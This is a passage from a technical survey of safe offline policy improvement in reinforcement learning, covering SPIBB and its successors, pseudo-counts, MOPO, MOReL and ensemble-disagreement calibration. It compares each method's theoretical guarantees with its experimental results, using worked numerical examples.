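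The square root is the count formula's error bound for a pair with exactly $N_\wedge$ visits. The factor in front converts this one-step error into an error in the return. The factor contains a 4 because the proof allows each of the two policies an error of $2V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root.

The bracket is the estimated gain over the baseline. It is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB may choose. A larger gain reduces the slack $\zeta$, and if the gain exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

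The visit counts of the rare pairs don't appear in the formula, even though their estimates may be badly wrong. Both policies take the rare actions with the same probability, but that alone doesn't justify leaving the counts out, because the new policy may reach those states more often. The proof therefore cuts each run into stretches. A stretch begins with a well-visited action and continues through any rare actions until the policy next takes a well-visited one. After its first action, a stretch follows the same probabilities under both policies. Since the baseline produced the data, the records contain at least $N_\wedge$ examples of stretches beginning with each well-visited pair, and the proof applies the count formula to whole stretches.

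The approximate algorithm of 2016 also treated the baseline's actions differently from other actions, but it did so by setting their errors to zero. SPIBB's proof instead relies on the data having come from the baseline.

The earlier guarantee, based on Theorem 8 of the 2016 paper, became useless if even one pair was rarely visited. Under Theorem 2, the SPIBB user sets the first term of the slack by choosing the threshold $N_\wedge$, and the data determine only how many pairs the policy can change. A threshold of 0 gives plain optimisation, and a threshold above every count in the data returns the baseline.

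### Thresholds of 10 and thresholds of two million

Laroche and colleagues mostly report thresholds between 5 and 20. In the 25-state grid, with $\delta=0.05$, the first term of the slack is 256 at a threshold of 5 and 128 at a threshold of 20. The baseline earns 0.4 there and no policy can earn less than 0, so every policy satisfies a guarantee with a slack of 0.4 or more. Subtracting the estimated gain lowers the slack by at most about 0.6, which is too little to change this. Reducing the first term to 0.4 would take about 2 million visits per pair.

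Scholl and colleagues did the same calculation for Wet Chicken, a test problem in which a boat on a river earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The river has 25 positions and the boat has five actions. They report that a slack of 8 with $\delta=0.05$ requires a threshold of 1,832,114, but the formula gives about 2.07 million (the printed figure matches $\delta=0.95$). Even a slack of 8 is generous, because the baseline earns only 9.1 more than a random policy (29.8 compared with 20.7). In their performance tests they used a threshold of 7, for which the first term of the slack is over 4,000.

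The safety of SPIBB in practice therefore depends on thresholds that the theorem doesn't cover. In the ward, suppose the hospital collects records until it has exactly 10 uses of the drastic treatment, and that it knows the value of the standard one accurately. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB may choose freely between the two. The drastic treatment will wrongly look better about 12% of the time, and when it does, SPIBB will recommend it for everybody. With 20 uses and a threshold of 20, this happens about 3% of the time. Both risks are lower than the 35% for plain optimisation with two uses, but a hospital that wanted a risk of 1% would need a higher threshold.

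A hospital that has only old records would also have trouble finding the right threshold. Scholl and colleagues chose theirs by trying several values and measuring the true performance of the resulting policies, which they could do because their test problems were computer programs. The hospital cannot measure the true performance of a policy it has never used.

### The grid and the random problems

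For the grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 trajectories to 10,000. They trained a policy on each dataset and calculated its return in the true environment. They report the mean return and the 1% CVaR, which here is the average return over the worst 1,000 runs. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy scores 0.6.

Both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except that the proven version fell slightly below it with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories. The worst runs of plain optimisation were far below the baseline. The relaxed version of SPIBB did better than the proven one. With a threshold of 20, both were cautious on small datasets and nearly optimal on large ones.

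The robust method did worse than plain optimisation even on average. Its policies stayed in the centre of the grid rather than going to the goal, and its worst runs were too poor to appear on the graph.

The reward-adjusted method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions, had a similar problem. In theory, the penalty for an action with $N$ visits should be about $100/\sqrt N$, but no reward in the grid is larger than 1, so Laroche and colleagues tried much smaller penalties. With $0.004/\sqrt N$ the policies still avoided the goal, and with $0.002/\sqrt N$ they were close to the policies from plain optimisation. With $0.003/\sqrt N$ the method was among the best on average, but some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. SPIBB was much less sensitive to its threshold, which matters when the user cannot tune the threshold.

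In another test, a policy that moved at random collected the data, which breaks the condition that the baseline must collect it. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly beat the other methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. This time the proven version did slightly better than the relaxed one. Laroche and colleagues explain that the relaxed version benefits when better actions are more common in the data, as they are when a sensible baseline collects it.

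A single grid could happen to suit the method, so they also generated random problems. Each has 50 states and four actions, and each action can lead to any of four next states. The only reward is for reaching a state that is hard to get to. They varied the quality of the baseline from nearly random to nearly optimal.

With a nearly random baseline, plain optimisation and the reward-adjusted method were best on average and in the worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious when there were few data. With a nearly optimal baseline, the two versions of SPIBB were the only methods that Laroche and colleagues count as safe in the worst 1% of runs. They accept some loss relative to the baseline in those runs, which they say Theorem 2 predicts. But at their threshold of 10, the first term of the slack is about 236, and no return is larger than 1. The theorem would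 therefore have allowed any loss, and the evidence for safety comes from the experiment.

That evidence is good for problems of this size, because even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 failures in 100,000 repetitions.

### What later work removes

Each of the later methods removes one restriction of SPIBB. They all still count visits.

| Method | What it removes | What it still counts |
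|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | The all-or-nothing threshold | Visits to each pair, to calculate its error |
| Estimated baseline | The need to know the baseline's probabilities | The same visits, now also to estimate the baseline |
| Decision points | The need to copy the baseline at all | Visits to each pair, against a threshold |
| Tree search | The need to compute a policy for every state | Visits in each state that the search reaches |
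| Shielded SPIBB | The assumption that the baseline is safe | Visits to each pair, for the threshold and for the safety limits |

### Soft limits and a corrected proof

SPIBB treats a pair with 9 visits as unknown and one with 10 as fully known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

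$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_b(a\mid x)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget when the action's error $e(x,a)$ is larger. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for rare pairs and $\epsilon/2$ for all others.

In the state with four actions, let the error be $1/\sqrt N$ and the budget 0.2. The best use of the budget starts by moving all of action 2's probability to action 3, which uses $0.4\times(0.158+0.2)=0.143$. The remaining 0.057 is enough to move about 0.06 from action 4 to action 3. The resulting probabilities are 0.1, 0, 0.76 and 0.14, compared with 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2 under SPIBB. The soft version can thus slightly change the probability of an action with only two visits.

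Nadjahi and colleagues found that Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. They also presented it as provably safe, but one of their proofs relies on an assumption that is usually false. It assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is at most $\kappa$ times the error at the current one, for some $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the assumption. Suppose an action appears 100 times in the data and leads to either of two end states with equal probability. Each end state then has about 50 visits. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so it grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. For a discount factor of 0.95, the assumption allows growth by a factor of less than 1.053. With more end states, the error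 grows more. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and data that satisfied the assumption at every state-action pair.

The other proof by Nadjahi and colleagues needs a different condition, which their algorithms do not enforce when they run to convergence. Scholl and colleagues correct this proof and build the condition into a new algorithm. In every state, the actions of the new policy must be worth at least as much on average as the baseline's, if the baseline takes over afterwards. To estimate these values, they average the returns that followed each pair in the records. The original proof had used values from the estimated model, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only to averages of independent quantities. The corrected guarantee is

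$$\rho(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,P^*)-\frac{\epsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\ln\frac{2|X||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $G_{\max}$ is the largest size that an observed return can have. At each step, an error in the estimated values can cost at most $\epsilon\,G_{\max}$, because the budget limits how much probability the policy moves on the strength of uncertain estimates. Summing over the discounted steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

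This error has no factor of $2^{|X|}$. The proof uses only the values of the baseline, which do not depend on the data, so it does not have to deal with a value function optimised on that data. But it assumes that the returns for each pair are independent, which is false for returns that overlap within the same trajectory.

In tests with 10,000 runs on random problems and on Wet Chicken, the corrected algorithm did slightly worse than the original Soft-SPIBB but better than SPIBB. A heuristic that counts only increases in probability against the budget did best in the family, but it has no proof.

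Scholl and colleagues then tested a meaningful guarantee by setting the slack to 8 on Wet Chicken, where the baseline earns 29.5 and the optimum is 43.1. After 10,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.7, barely above the baseline. After a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an inequality that also uses the observed variance. The guarantee held in every run. The policies improved slowly because a slack of 8 allows a budget of only 0.01. With a million steps spread evenly over 125 pairs, this budget lets the policy move about 10% of its probability from one action to another. They left SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed far more than 10 million steps to change the baseline policy at all.

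### When nobody can write down the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it needs them as input. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes showed in 2020 how to use an estimate instead, and Galesloot and colleagues use the same estimate in their experiments. The estimated probability of an action in a given state is the fraction of visits to that state on which the baseline took the action. If a state never occurs in the data, all its actions get the same probability.

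The estimated baseline is least reliable in rarely visited states, where SPIBB relies on it most. Suppose doctors treat a rare condition correctly 90% of the time and the records contain one such patient. In nine datasets out of ten, the estimated baseline always gives the correct treatment, and in the tenth it always gives the wrong one. These errors largely cancel in an average over many datasets, but they worsen the results on the worst datasets.

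Sharma and colleagues observed such an effect in a grid of 100 squares. When they replaced the true baseline with an estimate, SPIBB's results in the worst runs declined.

Their own method, published in 2024, does not need a copy. It looks for decision points, which are states where at least one action has $N_\wedge$ or more visits and an estimated value no lower than the baseline's average there. At a decision point, the policy takes the best such action. Everywhere else it defers to the doctor, who decides as before, so nobody has to describe how the doctor decides.

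In the state with four actions, the baseline's estimated average return is 0.58. Actions 2 and 3 have enough visits, but only action 3 has an estimated value above 0.58, so the decision-point method gives it all the probability. SPIBB had to leave 0.3 on the two rare actions because they had too few visits to estimate each one's value reliably. The decision-point method doesn't need those separate estimates, because it compares action 3 with the average return after all 70 visits to the state, only five of which came from the rare actions.

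To plan several steps ahead, the method treats everything that happens between two decision points as a single long step, much like the stretches in SPIBB's proof. Its guarantee is

$$\rho(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,P^*)-\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{C(N_\wedge)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N_\wedge)$ is the number of pairs with at least $N_\wedge$ visits. The total number of states doesn't appear, so states that the baseline hardly ever visits no longer weaken the guarantee. If all 100 pairs in the 25-state grid count as well visited, a slack of 0.1 takes about 300,000 visits per pair. SPIBB's formula requires about 33 million. The new figure is still far above the thresholds in use.

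The grid experiment used a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. This setup suits the method, which is designed to find a few well-documented mistakes. The method improved safely on the expert in the worst runs, and its average performance was as good as the other methods'.

A version of SPIBB for continuous states counts all records within a distance $r$ of the current state. Its guarantee allows an additional loss of $3\epsilon_r$, where $\epsilon_r$ bounds how much the value of an action can differ between states that close together. Someone has to supply $\epsilon_r$, since it cannot be computed from the counts. This version also plans only one step ahead and assumes that the agent follows the baseline afterwards.

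Sharma and colleagues applied SPIBB to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using a threshold of 50. The method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, which leaves a short list of recommendations for a doctor to review. It was the only method with a higher estimated return than the doctors'. As in the diuretic study, this estimate comes from old records, and no patient received the recommended treatment.

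### Searching from the present state

SPIBB's policy iteration has to evaluate every state in the model. According to Nadjahi and colleagues, the time needed for an exact evaluation grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so ten times as many states take 1,000 times as long. In 2023, Castellini and colleagues avoided evaluating every state by combining SPIBB with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action only for the current state.

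This removes a computational limit but doesn't change the need for data. The search has no basis for departing from the baseline in a state that is missing from the records.

### Safety limits computed from the data

In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues added their shield against unsafe states to SPIBB, for cases where the baseline itself may be dangerous. Shields normally require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety. This one uses the recorded data instead, but the user still has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible.

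The method puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/2N(x,a)}$, where $\delta_T$ is the accepted risk of error divided by the number of possible transitions. For each action, the method then calculates the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state before the target, assuming the safest available actions follow. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a limit $\theta$.

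In the ward, death is the unsafe state and home is the target. With an accepted risk of error of 0.1, the 198 records of the standard treatment give intervals of about ±0.11. In the worst case, 29% of patients go home and 21% die each day, so 42% eventually die. The drastic treatment has only two records, so its intervals exclude almost nothing, and in the worst case nearly every patient dies. With a limit of 0.45, the shield allows the standard treatment and blocks the drastic one. It also removes the drastic treatment from the baseline, whereas SPIBB alone would have kept it on one morning in 100. The return rises from 53.8 to 54.5.

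The shield blocks the drastic treatment here because there are few records of it. It would also block a safe treatment with two records, so the method can discard good actions that the baseline uses. The guarantee of improvement compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield has removed a valuable action, the new policy can satisfy the guarantee and still earn less than the original baseline.

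The safety guarantee also has a gap, because the shield does not account for risks the policy has already taken. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of disaster and otherwise leaves a safe way out. A shield with a risk limit of 0.2 allows it every time. A policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster, although every step was within the limit.

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without the shield on four problems, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size. Three of the problems had between 26 and 64 states. The fourth was a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, in which the player must reach a goal and avoid two ghosts that move at random. The thresholds were between 3 and 7, and the method estimated the baseline from the data.

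The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. In Frozen Lake, where the agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole, the shielded policies almost never had a negative return. With little data, they stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well. The shielded baseline sometimes got worse as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed and the fixed limit allowed more risky actions.

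The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it received a list of the unsafe states and a map of the possible transitions, while ordinary SPIBB received neither. Every unsafe state also had a negative reward, so avoiding those states raised the return directly.

The formal guarantee can hardly explain the gains on small datasets. In Pac-Man the risk limit was 0.01. If an action can lead straight to an unsafe state, showing that its risk is below that limit takes at least 15,000 visits to that state-action pair, even when no other transition needs an interval. The theorem also assumes that every state has an action within the limit. Where a state had none, the program allowed the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good. With few records, this fallback rule and the map of possible transitions probably account for most of the gains.

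## Estimated counts for neural networks: the helicopter task

A helicopter's exact position and speed almost never repeat, so SPIBB with a threshold above 1 returns the baseline. Laroche and colleagues wrote a second algorithm for such problems, SPIBB-DQN. It replaces SPIBB's table of action values with a neural network and the visit counts with estimates.

### Training a network on the SPIBB target

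SPIBB-DQN is a variant of DQN (deep Q-network). DQN's network takes a state and outputs a value for each action, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. In training on old records, each recorded transition has a state, an action, a reward $r$ and a next state $x'$. For each transition, training moves the network's value for the recorded action towards a target, which is $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in $x'$.

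The data may contain no examples similar to taking that best action in $x'$. If the network overestimates the action's value, the error enters the target, and further training spreads it to earlier states.

SPIBB-DQN changes only the target. Let $R$ be the set of rare actions in $x'$, those with a count below the threshold. The target becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in R}\pi_b(a'\mid x')\,Q(x',a')+\Big(\sum_{a'\notin R}\pi_b(a'\mid x')\Big)\max_{a'\notin R}Q(x',a')\Big],$$

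where $Q$ is the network's value. Suppose $x'$ is the state with four actions from the SPIBB example, the reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. DQN uses the value of action 1, which has only three visits, and gets a target of 0.81. SPIBB-DQN gives the two rare actions their baseline probabilities and the remaining 0.7 to action 3, so its target is $0.9\times(0.09+0.04+0.49)=0.56$.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, these targets have exactly one solution, the values of the policy that ordinary SPIBB finds. The proof requires exact counts and values that fully match the targets, but with a neural network in a continuous space, the counts are estimated and the values only approximate the targets.

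SPIBB-DQN does not estimate transition probabilities, but it still has to identify rare actions. For each recorded transition, it needs a count for every action the policy could take next, including those the baseline did not take. With 9 actions and 10,000 transitions, that makes 90,000 counts. Once the policy is in use, it also needs new counts in every state it reaches, so the dataset has to stay available. Laroche and colleagues report that computing the counts for 10,000 transitions took about 20 minutes, almost as long as the 25 minutes of training. The time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 30,000 transitions would take about three hours.

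### Counting by distance

The helicopter's state consists of four numbers: two for its position, each between 0 and 1, and two for its velocity, each between −1 and 1. Laroche and colleagues let every record of the same action contribute to the count according to its distance from the state in question:

$$\tilde N(x,a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\max\big(0,\,1-d(x,x_i)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two states. An estimated count like this is called a pseudo-count. Suppose the helicopter is at position (0.5, 0.5) with velocity (0, 0), and we want the pseudo-count for thrust to the right. The data contain three records.

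| Position | Velocity | Thrust | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0) | Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.4, 0) | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | Left | 0 | 0 |

The pseudo-count is 1.4. The last record adds nothing to it because its state matches exactly but its action is different. That record gives thrust to the left a pseudo-count of 1, and the other seven actions have 0.

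A pseudo-count can be high without any close matches. A hundred records at a distance of 0.9 give a count of 10, as ten exact matches would. If 10,000 records were spread evenly over all positions, velocities and actions, we calculate that each action would have a pseudo-count of about 190 for the hovering helicopter, although on average only 0.14 records of that action would lie within a distance of 0.1. With thresholds around 10, the method mostly identifies actions that the baseline seldom takes anywhere in a large region.

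### What happened in the helicopter task

The helicopter starts in one corner of a square map with a random velocity and should leave the map near the opposite corner. Its 9 actions combine backward, zero or forward thrust along each of two axes. Random noise disturbs its position and velocity at every step. The final reward is between −1 and 10, depending on where the helicopter leaves the map, or −1 if it goes too fast.

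To get a baseline, Laroche and colleagues trained an ordinary DQN in the live simulation, stopped before it was fully trained, and made its choices partly random. They then generated 20 datasets of each size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions) and trained 15 policies on each dataset for every threshold, which gave 300 runs for each combination of size and threshold.

Ordinary DQN, which corresponds to a threshold of 0, did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at every threshold from 1 upwards. At thresholds of 8 and above, it also beat the baseline in the worst 10% of runs. The reward-adjusted method stayed far below the baseline at every penalty tested.

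In a preliminary test on a single dataset, ordinary DQN produced very different policies from run to run, although only the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples had changed. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same data at thresholds of 4 and above. Laroche and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in the simulation. SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline when there was a lot of noise. When there was little, the baseline was already good, so there was less room for improvement.

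These results are good evidence that the method prevents the usual failures of DQN on old records. They are weaker evidence about rare failures than the 100,000 repetitions on the grid, because the worst 10% of 300 runs is only 30, and those could all come from two bad datasets out of 20.

The network's input was also a vector of four numbers, not an image. Laroche and colleagues say they chose a task where Euclidean distance makes sense. Away from the map's edges, a given thrust changes the velocity by the same amount everywhere, apart from noise, so even a fairly distant record is informative.

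The same formula fails on images. Suppose two 84-by-84-pixel pictures show the same scene, with brightness between 0 and 1, but sensor noise changes every pixel by 0.02. The distance between them is $0.02\times84=1.68$, so neither adds anything to the other's count. Dividing all distances by 10 would give the noise little effect, but a small object that appears in only one of the pictures would then hardly affect the distance either.

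### Counts from a density model

For larger tasks, Laroche and colleagues point to pseudo-counts that do not need a distance. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, compute them from a density model, which is a program that learns how probable each screen is. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen $x$ under the model, and let $\rho'$ be its probability after the model has trained on $x$ once more. If these were ordinary frequencies, with $\hat N$ sightings of $x$ among $\hat n$ screens, they would satisfy

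$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

Solving for the count gives

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Suppose a screen has probability $\rho=0.010$. If one more sighting raises it to $\rho'=0.012$, the pseudo-count is $0.010\times0.988/0.002=4.9$. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99. A familiar screen changes the model little, so it gets a high count. For images, both probabilities are tiny, so the formula is close to $1/(\rho'/\rho-1)$. The count is then about 10 if the probability rises by 10% and about 1 if it doubles.

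Bellemare and colleagues tested the formula on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the screens are not identical. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, but was only a fraction of that number. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times, and the ratio of the two pseudo-counts differed from the ratio of these numbers. The pseudo-count for the far side even rose slightly while the chicken only waited at the start, because the screens in the two situations look partly alike.

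The number of real visits that a threshold of 10 represents therefore depends on how fast the density model learns. Bellemare and colleagues give an example of a model whose probabilities converge to the correct values while its pseudo-counts shrink toward zero as a fraction of the real counts, because the model keeps adjusting too much after each new screen. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network as the density model, lists several requirements, including that seeing a screen must never make it less probable and that the learning rate must decay over time.

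These papers use pseudo-counts for exploration, where the agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. If a count is too high, the agent misses something worth exploring. In safe policy improvement, the same error lets the algorithm replace the baseline's action with a worse one.

### Similar inputs with different consequences

Both kinds of pseudo-count treat records from other states as if they came from the state in question. For the distance-based kind, we can write down the resulting error. Give each record of action $a$ the weight $w_i=\max(0,1-d(x,x_i))$ and estimate the next-state distribution at $x$ by the weighted frequencies. Then

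$$\|P^*(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\|_1\ \le\ \text{sampling error}+\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\|P^*(\cdot\mid x,a)-P^*(\cdot\mid x_i,a)\|_1}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The pseudo-count is a reasonable and even cautious substitute for the visit count in the first term. If the records are independent, the two records with weights 0.9 and 0.5 are equivalent to $(0.9+0.5)^2/(0.9^2+0.5^2)=1.85$ full records, which is more than the pseudo-count of 1.4.

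The last term measures how much the action's consequences differ between $x$ and the recorded states. More records at the same distances do not reduce it, and the count formula leaves it out. Bounding it requires assuming that the action has similar consequences in similar states, for example that the L1 distance between two next-state distributions is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. In the example with three records, this assumption would add $0.24L$ to the error bound.

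Even the helicopter does not satisfy this condition with a useful $L$. The noise in its position has a standard deviation of 0.025. From two starting positions 0.1 apart, the likely next positions are also 0.1 apart, or four standard deviations, so the two distributions hardly overlap and their L1 distance is 1.9. Pooling records still works in this task because the two next positions are close together and usually have similar values. A proof would need a limit on how quickly values change across states, similar to the one users must supply for the decision-point method for continuous states.

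Images can break this weaker condition too. Suppose a vehicle with a greyscale camera approaches a level crossing. The signal lamp fills one pixel, with brightness 0.5 when green and 0.3 when red. The data contain 100 nearly identical images with a green lamp in which the vehicle drove on safely. If the lamp is now red, the distance to each recorded image is 0.2, so driving on has a pseudo-count of 80, far above a threshold of 10. With two possible outcomes and $\delta=0.05$, the count formula gives an error bound of 0.30 for 80 visits. If driving on at red always ends in a collision, the true error is 2. Another thousand records at green would lower the bound to 0.09 without changing the true error.

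A density model does not protect against this, because it learns only which images are common, not what follows them, so it can easily treat the image with the red lamp as familiar.

### MOPO and MOReL

Two papers from 2020 use the model itself to estimate its error. Both train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data to predict the next state. Each network starts from different random values.

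In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. They optimise a policy in the learned model with the reward $r-\lambda u$, where $u(x,a)$ is the estimated error, and assume that $u$ is at least the model's true error at every state and action. If only a bound on the size of the value function is known, the error is the L1 distance and $\lambda$ is $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Their assumption about $u$ is then Assumption 1 of the 2016 paper with $u$ in place of $e$, and the penalty is the same as in the reward-adjusted method.

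Under this assumption, the penalised return of any policy $\pi$ is never above its true return, and it is at most $2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$ below it, where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of the estimated errors that $\pi$ meets in the learned model. The new policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return, so

$$\rho(\hat\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,P^*)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi_b).$$

The slack is small if the model is accurate on the baseline policy's trajectories. Suppose rewards are between −1 and 1 and the model's error is 0.01 at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slack is 1.8 and returns range from −10 to 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the slack is 198 and returns range from −100 to 100.

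In MOPO's program, each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and $u$ is the largest of the predicted standard deviations. This heuristic therefore measures the predicted noise in the outcome, not how much the networks' predictions differ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to choose.

MOPO scored higher than plain imitation of the data on 10 of 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots. On one of the other two, a one-legged hopper with a mixture of expert and mediocre data, imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO 23.7. The same algorithm without the penalty scored 56.0, so the penalty appears to have made the result worse. MOPO can also far outperform the behavior in its data. From records of a simulated animal running, it learned to jump under a new reward and scored 4,017, while the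 best recorded run scored 1,809 under that reward. An algorithm that returns to the baseline wherever records are scarce would probably not be able to do this.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit $\alpha$. In the model, every unknown pair leads to a final state with a heavy penalty. In practice, MOReL treats a pair as known if the largest difference between any two networks' predictions is below a threshold. SPIBB also has a threshold, but it keeps the baseline's action for pairs that fail it, whereas MOReL steers the policy away from them.

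Kidambi and colleagues also prove that the new policy is nearly as good as the baseline or better, given enough visits to every state-action pair the baseline visits. The required number of trajectories is proportional to $1/d_{\min}^2$, ignoring a logarithm, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest share of its time that the baseline spends at any of these pairs. If the baseline visits a million pairs equally often, $d_{\min}$ is one in a million, and the requirement is on the order of $10^{12}$ trajectories.

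Agreement among networks cannot provide the missing guarantee, because they all learn from the same records. Five networks trained on the ward's two lucky records of the drastic treatment may all predict that every patient goes home. Their disagreement would be close to 0 and their error would be 1. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that disagreement away from the data stays above a positive level for the rest of training if training does not move the networks' parameters too far. This supports using disagreement as a warning sign, but Assumption 1 requires an upper limit on the error, which a lower limit on disagreement does not give.

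### How well disagreement tracks real errors

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared penalties and found that those based on the whole ensemble correlated best with the model's true error. The best settings varied between tasks and were often far from those in the original MOPO experiments. *UNIQ* (2026) also treats the spread of an ensemble as a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs, but one whose scale depends on the task.

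Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured both properties on a published model of a four-legged robot. The model has five prediction networks with a shared core, and its developers use the disagreement among the networks as a penalty. Over 100-step forecasts, the disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the errors would be smaller than it, but only 4.6% were.

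One cause is that the program feeds the average prediction back to all five networks after every step, so their differences cannot build up as the error does. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. Even for a single step, the errors were larger than the spread between the networks' predictions implied. The networks also predict standard deviations, the kind of estimate MOPO uses, but these were no better because the training objective in the code rewards shrinking them to zero.

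A larger penalty can correct a spread that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor grows with forecast length. Singh therefore rescaled the spread separately for each length, using nine recorded episodes, and checked it on the tenth. The rescaled spread gave the right share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two, and a safety guarantee depends most on large errors. The study covers one robot with one gait. Singh did not train a policy, so the study does not show how much harm the wrong scale would do.

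Disagreement may also stop ranking errors well in the states a new policy visits. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested world models, networks that predict the future in a compressed representation. Disagreement ranked errors only near the training data and became less reliable further away. A score that took closeness to the training data into account ranked errors worse than disagreement alone in both tests on new data.

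### A 2026 theorem with the visit count in it

Deep learning methods without a transition model can also depend on counts. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, May 2026) presents an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions the data do not support and learns from several recorded steps at a time. Its policy mixes the estimated baseline $\hat\pi_b$, with weight $m$, and a newly learned policy $\hat\pi$, with weight $1-m$.

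In the main text, their Theorem 2 states that this mixture does at least as well as the estimated baseline. That version leaves out sampling error. The full version in the appendix assumes that the L1 error at each state-action pair is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, and it subtracts

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Bigg[\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N(x)}}\,\Bigg(1+m+(1-m)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid x)}\Big]}\Bigg)\Bigg]$$

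from the guaranteed return. $N(x)$, which the paper writes as $N(s)$, is the number of times state $x$ occurs in the data.

If states do not repeat, $N(x)$ is 1. With 9 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the term is then at least 59,400, even if the constant for the transition error is 1 and the rewards are known exactly. But no two returns can differ by more than 200. Reducing the term to 20 would take about 9 million visits to each state.

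A stronger penalty on unsupported actions cannot simply make up for this, because it increases the guaranteed gain only while the new policy differs from the baseline, and Kim and Oh note that a large penalty pushes the two together. The ratio of the two policies is also a problem. After a single visit to a state, the estimated baseline always takes the recorded action, so the ratio is infinite for any policy that might take a different one.

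The algorithm itself never counts states. Averaged over five runs, it scored higher than plain imitation on 27 of 29 datasets from simulated robots, the same on one and 0.1 points lower on one. These tasks have continuous states and actions, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them.

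## Average model error and small policy changes: Deep SPI on Atari

Pseudo-counts and ensemble disagreement are meant to measure how wrong an estimate is in a particular state. Another approach limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the old policy did, without measuring that error. Actions that the old policy rarely took have few records, so their estimates are unreliable, but the limit keeps those actions rare in the new policy.

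### A limit on the probability ratio

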